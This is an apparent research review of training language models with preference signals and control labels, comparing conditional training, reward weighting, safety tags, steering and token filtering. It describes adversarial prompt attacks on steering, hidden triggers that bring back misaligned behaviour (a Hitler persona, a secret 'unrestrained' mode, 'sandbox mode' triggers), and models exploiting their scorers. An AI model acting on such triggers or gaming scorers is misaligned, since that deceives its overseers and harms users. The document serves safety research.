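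Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) devised this loss to reduce repetition in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. When their ordinary model always chose the most probable token, 43% of the short token sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. At each position, their token-level loss lowers the probability of tokens that have already occurred and raises that of the actual next token. In Korbak and colleagues' version, the actual next token is the one to avoid, so the loss has no particular token to raise, and the other tokens share the lost probability, as with any penalty. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises even the original loss for making irrelevant tokens more probable. According to Welleck and colleagues' gradient analysis, this happens at α = 1 when the unwanted token has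 a probability above 0.5.

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) multiplies each segment's log-likelihood by a positive weight:

Σᵢ exp(R(sᵢ)/β) log π(sᵢ | earlier text)

With β = 0.5, the polite sentence gets a weight of exp(−0.04) = 0.96 and the insulting one exp(−1.6) = 0.20. A smaller β sharpens the contrast. RWR trains the model to imitate bad text less, so better alternatives gain probability by comparison, but it never directly lowers a token's probability.

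Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) subtracts an estimate V, made at each token, of the segment's reward. It maximises

α Σᵢ Σⱼ exp((R(sᵢ) − V(yⱼ))/β) log π(yⱼ | earlier text) − (1 − α) Σᵢ Σⱼ (V(yⱼ) − R(sᵢ))²

The second sum trains V, which comes from one extra layer on top of the language model, and α here balances the two tasks. Suppose V is −0.05 at the start of the insulting sentence and −0.60 after "You idiot". With β = 0.5, the first token gets a weight of exp(−1.5) = 0.22, while "ask a clerk" gets exp(−0.4) = 0.67. The harmless ending keeps more weight because the low reward was already predictable by then. If the insult came last, the harmless words before it would get the low weight instead, since V does not depend on later text.

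| Objective | Grain of the judgement | Token weight, "The train leaves at nine." | Token weight, "You idiot, ask a clerk." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | none | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering, t = −0.1 | document | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional training, t = −0.1 | segment | 1, after "good" | 1, after "bad" |
| Unlikelihood, t = −0.1, α = 1 | segment | 1 | −p/(1 − p) |
| RWR, β = 0.5 | segment | 0.96 | 0.20 |
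| AWR, β = 0.5 | segment | 1.06 if V is −0.05 | 0.22 to 0.67 |

Unlikelihood and AWR give different weights to tokens in the same segment, but no method in the table is given scores for individual tokens. The differences come from the model's own probabilities in unlikelihood and from V, which is learned from segment scores, in AWR.

### The models and their scorers

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens each. Each of their three tasks had an automatic scorer. For toxicity, the classifier Detoxify estimated the probability that a sentence was toxic. For personal data, the program Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses and phone numbers per character. For code, a style checker counted violations of PEP8, the Python style guide, per character. The prose came from the Pile, a large public text collection,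 and the code from GitHub.

The thresholds were strict. A single detected item of personal data, or a single violation in code, made a segment "bad". For toxicity, the paper gives a threshold of 0.00056. Rewards on this task are never positive, so the number makes sense only as a limit on the toxicity probability. On that reading, the "bad" label would have covered even text with a low toxicity score, such as the polite sentence in the example, at 0.02.

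The researchers had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt and ran the same scorers on them. The misalignment score is the average reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. They roughly estimated capability from the KL divergence between GPT-3's predictions and the model's on text written by GPT-3 (for code, by the related model Codex). They also tested the models on standard benchmarks.

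### What the comparison found

On toxicity, ordinary pretraining ended with a misalignment score of 0.0141 and conditional training with 0.0011, about 13 times lower. Conditional training's score was still falling when the data ran out. It also had the best score for personal data, and only filtering beat it on code style. Of the five methods, only conditional training was never beaten by another method on both misalignment and KL divergence in the same task, across all three tasks. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity a great deal but barely improved the scores for personal data and code style. RWR and AWR improved only slightly on ordinary training and tended to lose capability.

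The scorers used in training also graded the outputs, so the figures show how well each model learned to produce text that its scorer rates well. This matters little for code style, because the checker applies the published rules more or less directly. For toxicity, a sneer that Detoxify misses gets a "good" label in training and a good mark in the test. Scrubadub also flags names of people, places and organisations, so it counts "The train to Leeds leaves at nine" as containing personal data, and a model can score well by avoiding proper names. Unlike Lu and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues did not ask people to judge the texts.

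RWR's weak results are largely due to its settings. On toxicity, β was 1, and since the rewards lie between −1 and 0, the weights lie between 0.37 and 1. Even a perfect fit to these weights makes a toxic sentence at most 2.7 times rarer, so RWR could not have matched a 13-fold reduction sentence by sentence. For personal data and code, β was 10. A 40-character line with one violation has a reward of −0.025 and a weight of 0.9975, so training on it is almost the same as ordinary training. The researchers chose the best β they tried, judging by both misalignment and KL divergence, so a smaller β may have reduced capability too much. But with weights so close to 1, RWR should have kept nearly all its capability on personal data and code, and the printed formula does not explain a loss on those tasks.

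Batch size is another complication. On toxicity, RWR and AWR processed 1,024 sequences per update and the other methods 64. They therefore made a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text. The average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned the finished models, suggest that this mattered:

| Objective | Toxicity models | Personal-data models |
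|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with random initial weights, trained on GLUE alone, reached 53.4, so RWR's toxicity model had learned little that helped. For personal data, where both methods used the normal batch size, AWR matched ordinary training and RWR came within its margin of error. Both methods look much worse on toxicity, but the large batches used there are at least as likely a reason as reward weighting itself. AWR had already averaged only 34.3 in the robot experiments of Chen and colleagues, against 46.4 for plain imitation and 74.7 for the labelled model. The AWR figure came from an earlier paper, though, so that comparison is uncertain too.

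Conditional training slightly outperformed ordinary pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, while the unlikelihood model trained to avoid toxicity did very badly. Every method fell behind ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write working programs, though filtering caught up when a model had 100 attempts per problem. Yet filtering had the largest capability loss on code by KL divergence. This measure of closeness to GPT-3 or Codex is evidently an imperfect guide to what a model can do, and it favours models trained the way those two were.

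### Hostile prompts

Unprompted text shows what a model tends to write by default. For a harder test, Korbak and colleagues used another language model, InstructGPT, to write prompts meant to draw out bad text. Over ten rounds, they gave InstructGPT some of the most successful prompts so far and had it write more like them.

Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. On toxicity and personal data, the average score of conditional training after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than that of ordinary training. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal data, where it did no better than ordinary training. The unlikelihood model that did well on toxicity also failed at predicting last words, so the training may have damaged its general ability to continue a text. No method's score levelled off, so more rounds would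 probably have raised them all further.

Conditional training made failures rarer on average across the whole pool of prompts, but on two of the three tasks it did not lower the score for the worst single prompt. On toxicity, the worst prompt averaged 0.96 with the ordinary model, 0.16 with the conditional one and 0.008 with the unlikelihood one. On personal data, however, the worst prompt scored 0.036 with the ordinary model and 0.058 with the conditional one, and on code it scored 0.41 and 0.71. The code scores include violations in the prompt itself, which may account for part of that gap, but the personal-data scores cover only the model's response.

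The placement of the label in this test may have contributed. The program put the "good" token before the hostile prompt, and the model continued directly from the prompt. In training, an offensive sentence would have had a "bad" label, so the model had to continue from a combination that was rare or absent in its training data.

### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and correct it afterwards. To compare this with using a different objective from the start, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50% and 90% of the training data and switched to each of the five objectives for the rest, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Conditional training from the start scored better than any of these late corrections, with a considerable gap on toxicity and personal data.

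The paper is inconsistent about how many tokens the later runs used. For personal data, it reports 0.0013 for conditional training from the start, 0.0018 for "finetuning on 1.6B tokens" and 0.0023 for "finetuning on 3.3B tokens". The last label cannot be right, because 3.3 billion tokens is the budget for the entire training. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis with the study as one of its chapters, repeats the error. The experimental set-up leaves about 330 million tokens after the 90% point. The researchers' summary post, also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, gives 330 million as well. With this correction, the scores follow the amount of scored text in the expected order:

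| Tokens trained with the value signal | Misalignment score, personal data |
|---|---|
| 330 million | 0.0023 |
| 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |

The uncorrected label would suggest that about twice as much fine-tuning made the model worse. The corrected ratio between the first and last rows is about 1.8, a little below the factor of two to three by which the paper claims pretraining with feedback was more effective than the short fine-tuning.

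In the summary post, the researchers explain the gap with their Fresh Start Hypothesis, that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They say they have no strong evidence for it. The three rows are not strong evidence either, because the models that started earlier also saw more scored text, and the extra text alone could produce the same order.

Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage because the control tokens were new to the model. Introducing them made both its text and its capabilities worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which was nearly a third of the shorter run. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not cover the method that developers most often used for such corrections at the time. According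 to the summary post, pretraining with feedback will probably need more data than reinforcement learning to produce a deployable assistant, but it could reduce how much reinforcement learning is needed later.

The difference was larger on hostile prompts. On the personal data task, the model trained with labels from the start took ten rounds of these prompts to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one. Conditional training throughout pretraining was clearly more robust than late fine-tuning on both prose tasks.

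### Why a label may work better than a weight

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, RWR and conditional training would both learn a reweighted version of the original text distribution p. RWR would learn a distribution proportional to p(s) exp(R(s)/β). As Korbak explains in the thesis, conditional training approximates p(text | good), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(text) p(good | text).

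Suppose the two example sentences are equally common after some earlier text. With β = 1, as in the toxicity experiment, RWR would still give the insulting sentence a probability of 31%. This falls to 17% with β = 0.5 and to 0.04% with β = 0.1. An ideal conditional model would give it a probability of zero after a "good" label.

A small β stops the model from learning from much of its data, even though it seems to solve the problem. At β = 0.1, the insulting sentence has a weight of 0.0003, so RWR in effect deletes it. Even a mildly suspect sentence with a reward of −0.20 has a weight of only 0.14. The weight determines both how often the model will write something similar and how much it learns from the sentence about grammar, facts and the way people talk. Conditional training separates these effects, because the model learns from the insult at full weight and the label determines whether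 the model reproduces it.

The researchers give this explanation in the summary post and cite the GLUE scores as evidence that conditional models learn useful features from all the data. The scores fit the explanation but are weak evidence for it. Conditional training scored higher on GLUE than filtering by 0.4 points for the toxicity models and 1.1 for the personal data models. The first difference is smaller than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs, and the second is not much larger than that variation.

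According to the post, labels also make a model less likely to exploit mistakes in the scorer. Conditional training teaches the model to imitate human text that scores above a threshold, with no benefit from scoring higher, whereas maximising reward pushes the model towards text that scores ever higher. The scorer's mistakes still affect conditional training, because any insult it misses is labelled as good text.

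Full-weight learning also leaves the model able to write bad text after a "bad" control token. Its good behaviour therefore depends on the operator supplying the right token and blocking the wrong one. RWR and unlikelihood don't depend on this, because they change what the model writes when no control token is given.

### Segment labels and the question of grain

CTRL placed a code for the text's source once at the start of each sequence, and Quark placed its reward token before each whole text. Korbak and colleagues write that conditional training worked "substantially better" with a label before every segment than with one label per document. They give no figures for the document-label version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

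Their main results do not isolate the effect of grain either, because conditional training used scores for segments while filtering used scores for whole documents. Korbak calls this "an unfortunate mismatch" in a footnote to the thesis. He describes the conditional training threshold there as token-level, but the labels apply to segments. Korbak explains that filtering parts of documents would have required further changes so that the model could still generate complete ones. When conditional training does better than filtering, the reason could be that labeling works better than deletion or that sentences are a better unit than documents.

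For toxicity, filtering removed documents with an average toxicity probability above 0.00078, so a document with one sentence at 0.80 would have needed more than a thousand sentences at zero to stay in. Few insults can have slipped through this way, so averaging over whole documents mainly caused filtering to discard a lot of clean text. For code, the limit was 0.00236 violations per character, averaged over lines, so a file could still pass if one 40-character line in eleven had a violation. Conditional training labelled every such line "bad", yet filtering produced the better style score on this task, even though its judgement was coarser and more lenient.

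Code style may be a special case, because a file's author tends to follow the style guide throughout or not at all, which makes the file's average informative about each line. Whether a line violates PEP8 can also depend on the lines before it. An insult in a long discussion is more isolated, so a sentence label captures information that a document label loses.

Segment labels may also help by giving the model practice in returning to good text after bad, which a single label for the document would not. In a labelled document, a polite sentence often follows a rude one, with a "good" token between them. The toxicity and personal-data tests made little use of this, because the program supplied "good" once at the start and blocked both control tokens afterwards. Only the code task let the model write a new "good" token before each line.

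A fair test of granularity would apply the same treatment to whole documents and to single sentences. It would compare labeling documents with labeling sentences, and deleting documents with deleting sentences. Loss masking could replace deletion in the second comparison, which would avoid leaving gaps in the text.

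## Do richer labels make conditional training more robust?

Korbak and colleagues used control tokens that marked each sentence only as good or bad. Later researchers instead used warnings, web addresses, plain-language descriptions and hundreds of semantic features. More detailed labels can steer a model more precisely, but whether the steering withstands adversarial text also depends on who can set the label and whether other text can have the same effect.

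### Warnings and web addresses

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a single warning tag. They scored web text for harm and inserted the tag only in harmful passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passages' length. While the model writes, a search procedure checks how probable the tag would be as the next token after each of several candidate continuations. It drops the half where the tag is most probable and keeps the most likely continuation from the rest. The procedure always drops half, so it can avoid the most suspect candidates but cannot stop when all of them are harmful.

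To test how well safety lasts, the researchers gave their models ordinary safety training, fine-tuned them on school mathematics, and then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten versions of riskier text | 33.6% |
| The same, with examples of refusals | 25.1% |
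| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Tag in pretraining | about 8% |
| Raw web text, tag only in fine-tuning | about 30% |

Maini and colleagues compare the last two rows and conclude that the tag has to be there from the start. But the model in the 8% row probably also learned from the rewritten text, refusals, and moral lessons, which had already lowered the rate to 20.0% without a tag. A fairer estimate of the tag's effect is the drop from 20.0% to about 8%, and the search procedure may account for part of that drop.

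Some labels require no annotation. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's web domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. They omitted the domain for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. After 160 billion tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched the average benchmark score of a model trained the standard way on 240 billion.

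The domain also affects the finished model's output when it is included in the prompt. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made toxic text several times less likely. On a test of common sense, a trivia site's address raised the score from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Even invented addresses improved the average score slightly. The address is ordinary text, so anyone who writes the prompt can choose it.

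### A channel the text cannot write to

A user who cannot set the label may still be able to imitate its effect. Castillo and colleagues explain why with a model that has learned from several kinds of text, f:

p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) p(f | text)

Suppose "idiot" has a probability of 0.2 after "you" in rude writing and 0.001 in polite writing. If the conversation so far makes rude writing 5% likely, the probability of "idiot" is about 0.01. If a few hostile sentences raise that 5% to 90%, the probability of "idiot" rises to about 0.18. If an operator fixes f as polite, p(f | text) drops out of the formula and the probability stays at 0.001 in this example. The text can still affect the probability through the other factor, which also depends on it.

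Castillo and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, around this idea. Their labels come from a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. They used a language model to remove unclear features, merged the remaining features that had similar meanings, and selected the groups that best covered the training text. This left 844 units, each with a short description. The label for each segment lists up to 48 units that are present and up to 48 that are absent.

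A separate encoder network processes these lists. The main network, which writes the text, can use the encoder's output but cannot change it. In an ordinary prompt, by contrast, instructions and user text share one channel. During generation the next segment doesn't exist yet, so the model predicts its label from the text so far. An operator can blend these predictions with a chosen setting or replace them with it. The setting can come from example texts or a one-sentence description.

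The researchers use information theory to explain why the model learns to read the labels. Let C be the earlier text, Y the next segment and F its label. A model that ignores F cannot bring its average loss on a segment below the entropy H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the segment that remains after reading the earlier text. A model that uses F can go as low as H(Y | C, F). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

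H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F) = I(Y; F | C)

If a polite and an insulting continuation are equally likely and the label determines which one follows, the label provides one bit of information. If the earlier text already determines this, the label adds no information and training doesn't teach the model to use it. Castillo and colleagues therefore cut the documents at 15% of the segment boundaries and joined the pieces to other documents, which makes the earlier text less predictive of what follows.

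A good/bad label carries at most one bit of information per segment, while a list of features can carry much more. Training should therefore push the model harder to use richer labels, but this doesn't establish whether the model will follow the label or the text when they conflict. In a smaller model, the spliced documents made steering about 12% stronger at the highest setting but made little difference to resistance to hostile prompts.

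### Steering under attack

To measure that resistance, the researchers steered models towards 50 concepts and let attackers add text to the user's request. The attackers tried to remove the concept from the answer while keeping the answer fluent. A language model scored how strongly each concept was present, from 0 to 2.

Two of the comparison models were versions of Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, fine-tuned on conversations steered in the same way. One received the concept as an instruction, and the other received a list of Castillo and colleagues' units with a level for each. The list follows the style of SteerLM, a 2023 method by Dong and colleagues that puts such attribute lists in the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which are stronger models trained on at least twenty times as many tokens, were only prompted. The table gives the share of each method's concept score that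 remained.

| Model and method | Prompts optimised by a language model | Input vectors optimised by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, setting from examples | 92% | 81–91% |
| Mancelle-3B, setting from a sentence | 88% | 81–92% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on instructions | 85% | 33–42% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on SteerLM-style lists | 73% | 33–42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 26% | about half or less |
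| SmolLM3-3B, prompted | 19% | about half or less |

Fine-tuning an ordinary model on steered conversations worked nearly as well as the special architecture against optimised prompts, but was less robust to stronger attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 2 of 37 steered concepts in Mancelle-3B when the setting came from examples and 1 of 33 when it came from a sentence. It broke 21 of 47 in the Pythia model that followed instructions and 11 of 33 in the one that followed lists. The gradient attack, which needs full access to the model and can use inputs that correspond to no real words, widened the gap.

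These results give little evidence on whether richer labels matter, because Mancelle-3B combines many labels with a separate encoder, spliced documents and an early start, and Castillo and colleagues did not test a good/bad label in the same architecture. The SteerLM-style model comes closest to testing a rich vocabulary alone, since it used the same units in an ordinary prompt. It had no consistent advantage over the instruction-following model, keeping less of its steering under the optimised prompts (73% against 85%) but more under the trained attacker (82% against 69%).

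The researchers trained a version of Mancelle with 412 million parameters and an ordinary model with 399 million on the same data. After the attacks, the steered concepts scored between 1.25 and 1.50 in the small Mancelle when the setting came from examples, and at most 0.83 in the ordinary model. But the ordinary model started from a much lower score and kept about the same proportion of it. The experiment supports the claim that conditional pretraining makes steering stronger, but gives less support to the claim that each bit of steering is harder to undo.

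The method also has drawbacks. Mancelle-3B scored 0.317 on a combined benchmark, below the fine-tuned Pythia model's 0.338. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to repeating the training text nearly ten times. Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because the small Mancelle scored 0.154, below the 0.221 of a control trained on the same data. Labelling took 5 to 10% of the computing budget, but the researchers estimate that without the repetition it would take about half as much computing as pretraining.

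The protection also covers only attacks made through the input. An attacker who can alter the network directly gains about as much against Mancelle-3B as against other models. Subtracting a concept's direction from Mancelle-3B's internal activity removed up to 39% of the steering while the answers stayed mostly fluent. Ordinary steering methods lost between 10 and 65% in the same test.

### Unwanted behaviour behind a label

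The main objection to conditional training is that the model keeps the unwanted behaviour, as it does in Korbak and colleagues' method, which ties that behaviour to a "bad" token. Anyone who controls the label, or leads the model to infer the wrong one, can elicit the behaviour.

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) built such a switch on purpose. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to answer each risky question in three ways: helpfully within the law, without restraint, or with a refusal. The mode depends on a random string that the server adds to the system prompt, out of the user's sight. In the lawful mode, attacks lowered the model's safety score by only 3.8%, compared with an average of 21.5% for other models. Si and colleagues intend the unrestrained mode for internal testing and rely on the secrecy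 of its string to protect it.

A developer can also use labels to add restrictions. In *MOSAIC*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) left an already safety-trained model unchanged and learned five vectors for each of five topics that may be unsuitable for minors, such as betting and alcohol. Placing a topic's vectors before a request makes the model refuse that topic. With four topics active at once, the 8-billion-parameter model refused every request it should have refused and 1.8% of those it should have answered. With written instructions instead, it refused 44.5% and 13.9%, respectively. Removing the vectors restores the ordinary model, so the switch itself creates no new harmful mode.

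Inoculation prompting labels bad behaviour during training and omits the label at test time. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. The researchers added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it for testing. The broad misbehaviour almost disappeared, though the model still wrote insecure code.

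Their explanation is consistent with the gradient of the ordinary loss, which is smaller for tokens the model already expects. The prompt makes bad answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. Prompts that didn't describe the fault had no such effect. But a system prompt about the code the model writes could still bring out the broad misbehaviour, even if it didn't mention malice.

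*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) shows that the trigger can be even less specific. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the training format. Most of the inoculated models did so in 1% or less when tested with no system prompt. Restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also raised it substantially. The model seems to have learned to respond more to the label's words than to their meaning.

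Training on answers that the model itself had written reduced this problem. In a test with deliberately false trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers misbehaved in about 12% of cases under the exact training prompt, compared with 22% when another model had written the answers. It did not misbehave under similar or opposite prompts. The benefit did not extend to every model tested.

An invented word might avoid accidental triggers, because no ordinary prompt contains it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new quarantine token to a 120-billion-parameter model. They midtrained it on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave only in the context this token names. They then trained the model to give dangerous advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

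| System prompt in the test | Dangerous advice | Other misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no special midtraining | 49% | 41% |
| Ordinary assistant, after midtraining | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox mode", after midtraining | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation mode", after midtraining | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine mode", after midtraining | 51% | 37% |

The last three prompts use ordinary English words and don't contain the token. Midtraining had linked the token to a meaning, so words with a similar meaning could trigger the same behaviour. Inoculation prompting alone did better on dangerous advice and about equally well on other misbehaviour. Midtraining on six times as many documents didn't solve the problem either, and the rates were higher than with 300 million tokens.

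### Can the model recognise what it has learned to write?

Leaving out the labels does not remove the hidden behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers, with no inoculation. The model misbehaved in less than 0.4% of cases on standard questions, but in 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers like code. The coding format had accidentally become a label, whereas a deliberate control token at least gives the developer something to monitor and block.

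Defenders of conditional training also argue that a model must have seen bad text to recognise it. SafeLM's search relies on this, since it uses the tag's probability as a warning. The model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the one trained on everything. This is weak evidence for the view, because selecting the safest text also changes the topics and variety of the data. Rathi and Radford's medical models also support it, since blank markers led to better refusals than loss masking did.

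Supplying a label may also give a model less practice in inferring what the label describes. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial languages in which models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden properties from short prompts, but caught up when the prompts were longer. SafeLM and Mancelle-3B avoid part of this problem because their training also requires them to predict the labels. Gao and colleagues leave the web domain out of the loss, so their model gets no direct practice in predicting it.

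Recognition still has to affect what the model does. A model could recognize insults perfectly and still write one if the operator has set it to produce one.

### Robust control and robust values

Castillo and colleagues tested robust control, which means that an operator's setting survives text written by other people. This differs from a robust value, which is a disposition that carries over to unseen cases and survives hostile prompts and further training. They describe their aim as a structure that does not commit the model to particular values, and the same mechanism could hold a model to politeness or to rudeness. Their concepts were topics such as rental services, ecology and mortgages. With the mortgage setting at full strength, Mancelle-3B explained the high price of Kobe beef in terms of credit risk and real estate.

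When nobody sets the separate channel, Mancelle-3B predicts its own labels from the text, so whoever writes the text regains influence over the labels. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might exploit this, but they expect an attack would require access to the model's internals.

Even a well-meaning operator can get the setting wrong. When the researchers wrote a sentence describing what the model should avoid, their method for turning sentences into settings picked up the concept and steered the model towards it. An instruction to avoid insults could produce more of them. Reversing the sign of a setting for the concept worked better, but the operator has to know to do that.

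SafeLM comes closer to testing values, because fine-tuning on mathematics can change the model's behaviour without anyone choosing a harmful label. In that experiment, the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons together lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 18.8 percentage points compared with raw web text. The tag and any help from the search lowered it by about 12 more points.

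## What happens when only some tokens are trained on?

Token selection gives each token's loss a weight of 1 or 0, as loss masking does, without changing the context. A control token changes the context in which a model learns a sentence but keeps every word in the loss. If "idiot" is masked in the sentence "He called the clerk an idiot and had to leave", the losses on "and had to leave" still send gradients back through it, so the model can still learn something about what the word means. Because the weights can only be 1 or 0, the results depend mostly on how the developer chooses the tokens.

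### Choosing tokens by excess loss

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained on only selected tokens to make pretraining more efficient. They first tracked the loss of individual tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss stayed low for 51% of tokens, stayed high for 11%, rose for 12% and clearly fell for only 26%. Much of the training therefore seemed to go into tokens the model already knew or could not learn.

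To find the useful tokens, they trained a second model, q, on a small collection of good text. They call it a reference model, although it is not the frozen starting copy that DPO uses. A token's excess loss is its loss under the current model minus its loss under q:

log q(yₜ | earlier text) − log π(yₜ | earlier text)

In each batch, only the tokens with the highest excess loss (the current model's loss minus q's) get a weight of 1. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.05 and q gives it 0.5, the excess loss is 2.3 and the token is probably selected. Excess loss is about 0 for a digit in a random serial number, which is equally hard for both models to predict, and for a word ending that is easy for both. If q was trained only on polite text, it might give "idiot" a probability of 0.001 where the current model gives it 0.01. The excess loss is then −2.3, and the insult is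 not trained on. The value signal comes from the choice of training text for q, since nobody has labelled the insult itself.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on mathematics. With 60% of the tokens selected, the small model averaged 38.1% over nine tasks, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training on the same text. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 55.8% to 66.2%. Some of this gain probably comes from the text used to train q, because the ordinarily trained models did not benefit from those half a billion tokens, which included GPT-written solutions. When Lin and colleagues instead scored tokens with a model trained on the ordinary corpus, the average improvement was at most 3.3%.

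### Keeping medical knowledge out

Rathi and Radford instead used zero weights to prevent a model from learning medicine, which they chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tried to preserve everything else, including the neighbouring field of biology.

Their labels came from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. One language model wrote a short explanation of each feature, and another judged whether the explanation was medical. They dropped features with unreliable explanations, which left 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were active on it at least four standard deviations above their mean. They required two because general health features also activate on biochemistry words. They then spread the label from these tokens to neighbouring tokens with any activity on a medical feature.

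Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used it to label only a sample, then trained a classifier that needs far less compute on 8.2 million of the sample's tokens. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, with a linear layer on top. On web text, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed tokens and false alarms, was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters.

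Deciding token by token what to train on mattered more than having a label for each token. When Rathi and Radford trained the classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents, it identified medical tokens almost as well as one trained on token labels. The resulting filters were slightly less effective, and the gap grew with the size of the language model. Averaging over many documents probably helps, as it does when each reply gets a single score. The word "the" appears in both medical and non-medical documents, while "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones.

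They then trained language models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. Besides loss masking, they tested removal, which also replaced each medical token with a blank marker, and document filtering, which dropped whole documents.

One measure of the damage to medical knowledge is how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used with token removal, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The 1/7,000 figure is only a rough estimate, because it appears to extend the measured curve beyond its end. Compute-optimal training needs computing power roughly in proportion to the square of the parameter count, so an unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the budget would have about 22 million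 parameters, fewer than any model in the series.

Prediction loss also makes loss masking look more effective than it is, because masking acts directly on that loss. However, the models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores on science and the humanities stayed about the same, and their biology scores fell slightly. Their free answers to health questions were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masked model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

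Token filtering has an advantage over document filtering because medical text is scattered across documents. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, and about half the tokens in the documents that the classifier rejected weren't medical. Korbak and colleagues' document filter also discarded clean text. In a series of 521-million-parameter models, Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered text from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering always harmed knowledge of biology less than document filtering did.

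Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started after 40% of training. Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels also made it much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model then learns less about everything else.

Filtering also withstood fine-tuning much better than RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of the unwanted topic. At 1.8 billion parameters, RMU started with a loss on medical text three times as high as token removal, but most of that loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. Even the effect of document filtering lasted 1.5 times as long. The filtered models had to learn the medical knowledge that RMU had hidden but left in the network.

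### Refusing what the model has never seen

Token removal doubled refusals of new health questions without notably increasing refusals of ordinary requests, even though a model without medical knowledge might have been unable to recognise medical questions and so been hard to train to refuse them. The model trained with document filtering generalised poorly. It refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, although it did somewhat better when the refusal was a single special token instead of a sentence.

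Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learns to separate trained tokens from untrained ones. After filtering, a word like "thrombus" is almost new to the model, so refusal training only has to connect unfamiliarity with refusing. To check this, they trained linear classifiers on the models' internal activity. The filtered models could distinguish medical from other text almost as well as the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models got larger. Among small models, those with token filtering were much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so they could detect that a text was unfamiliar but not identify its subject.

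This account may also explain why loss masking did not improve refusals. The loss-masked model never learned to predict medical words, but it still received them as input throughout pretraining. The medical words in a health question were therefore unfamiliar input only for the model trained with those words removed.

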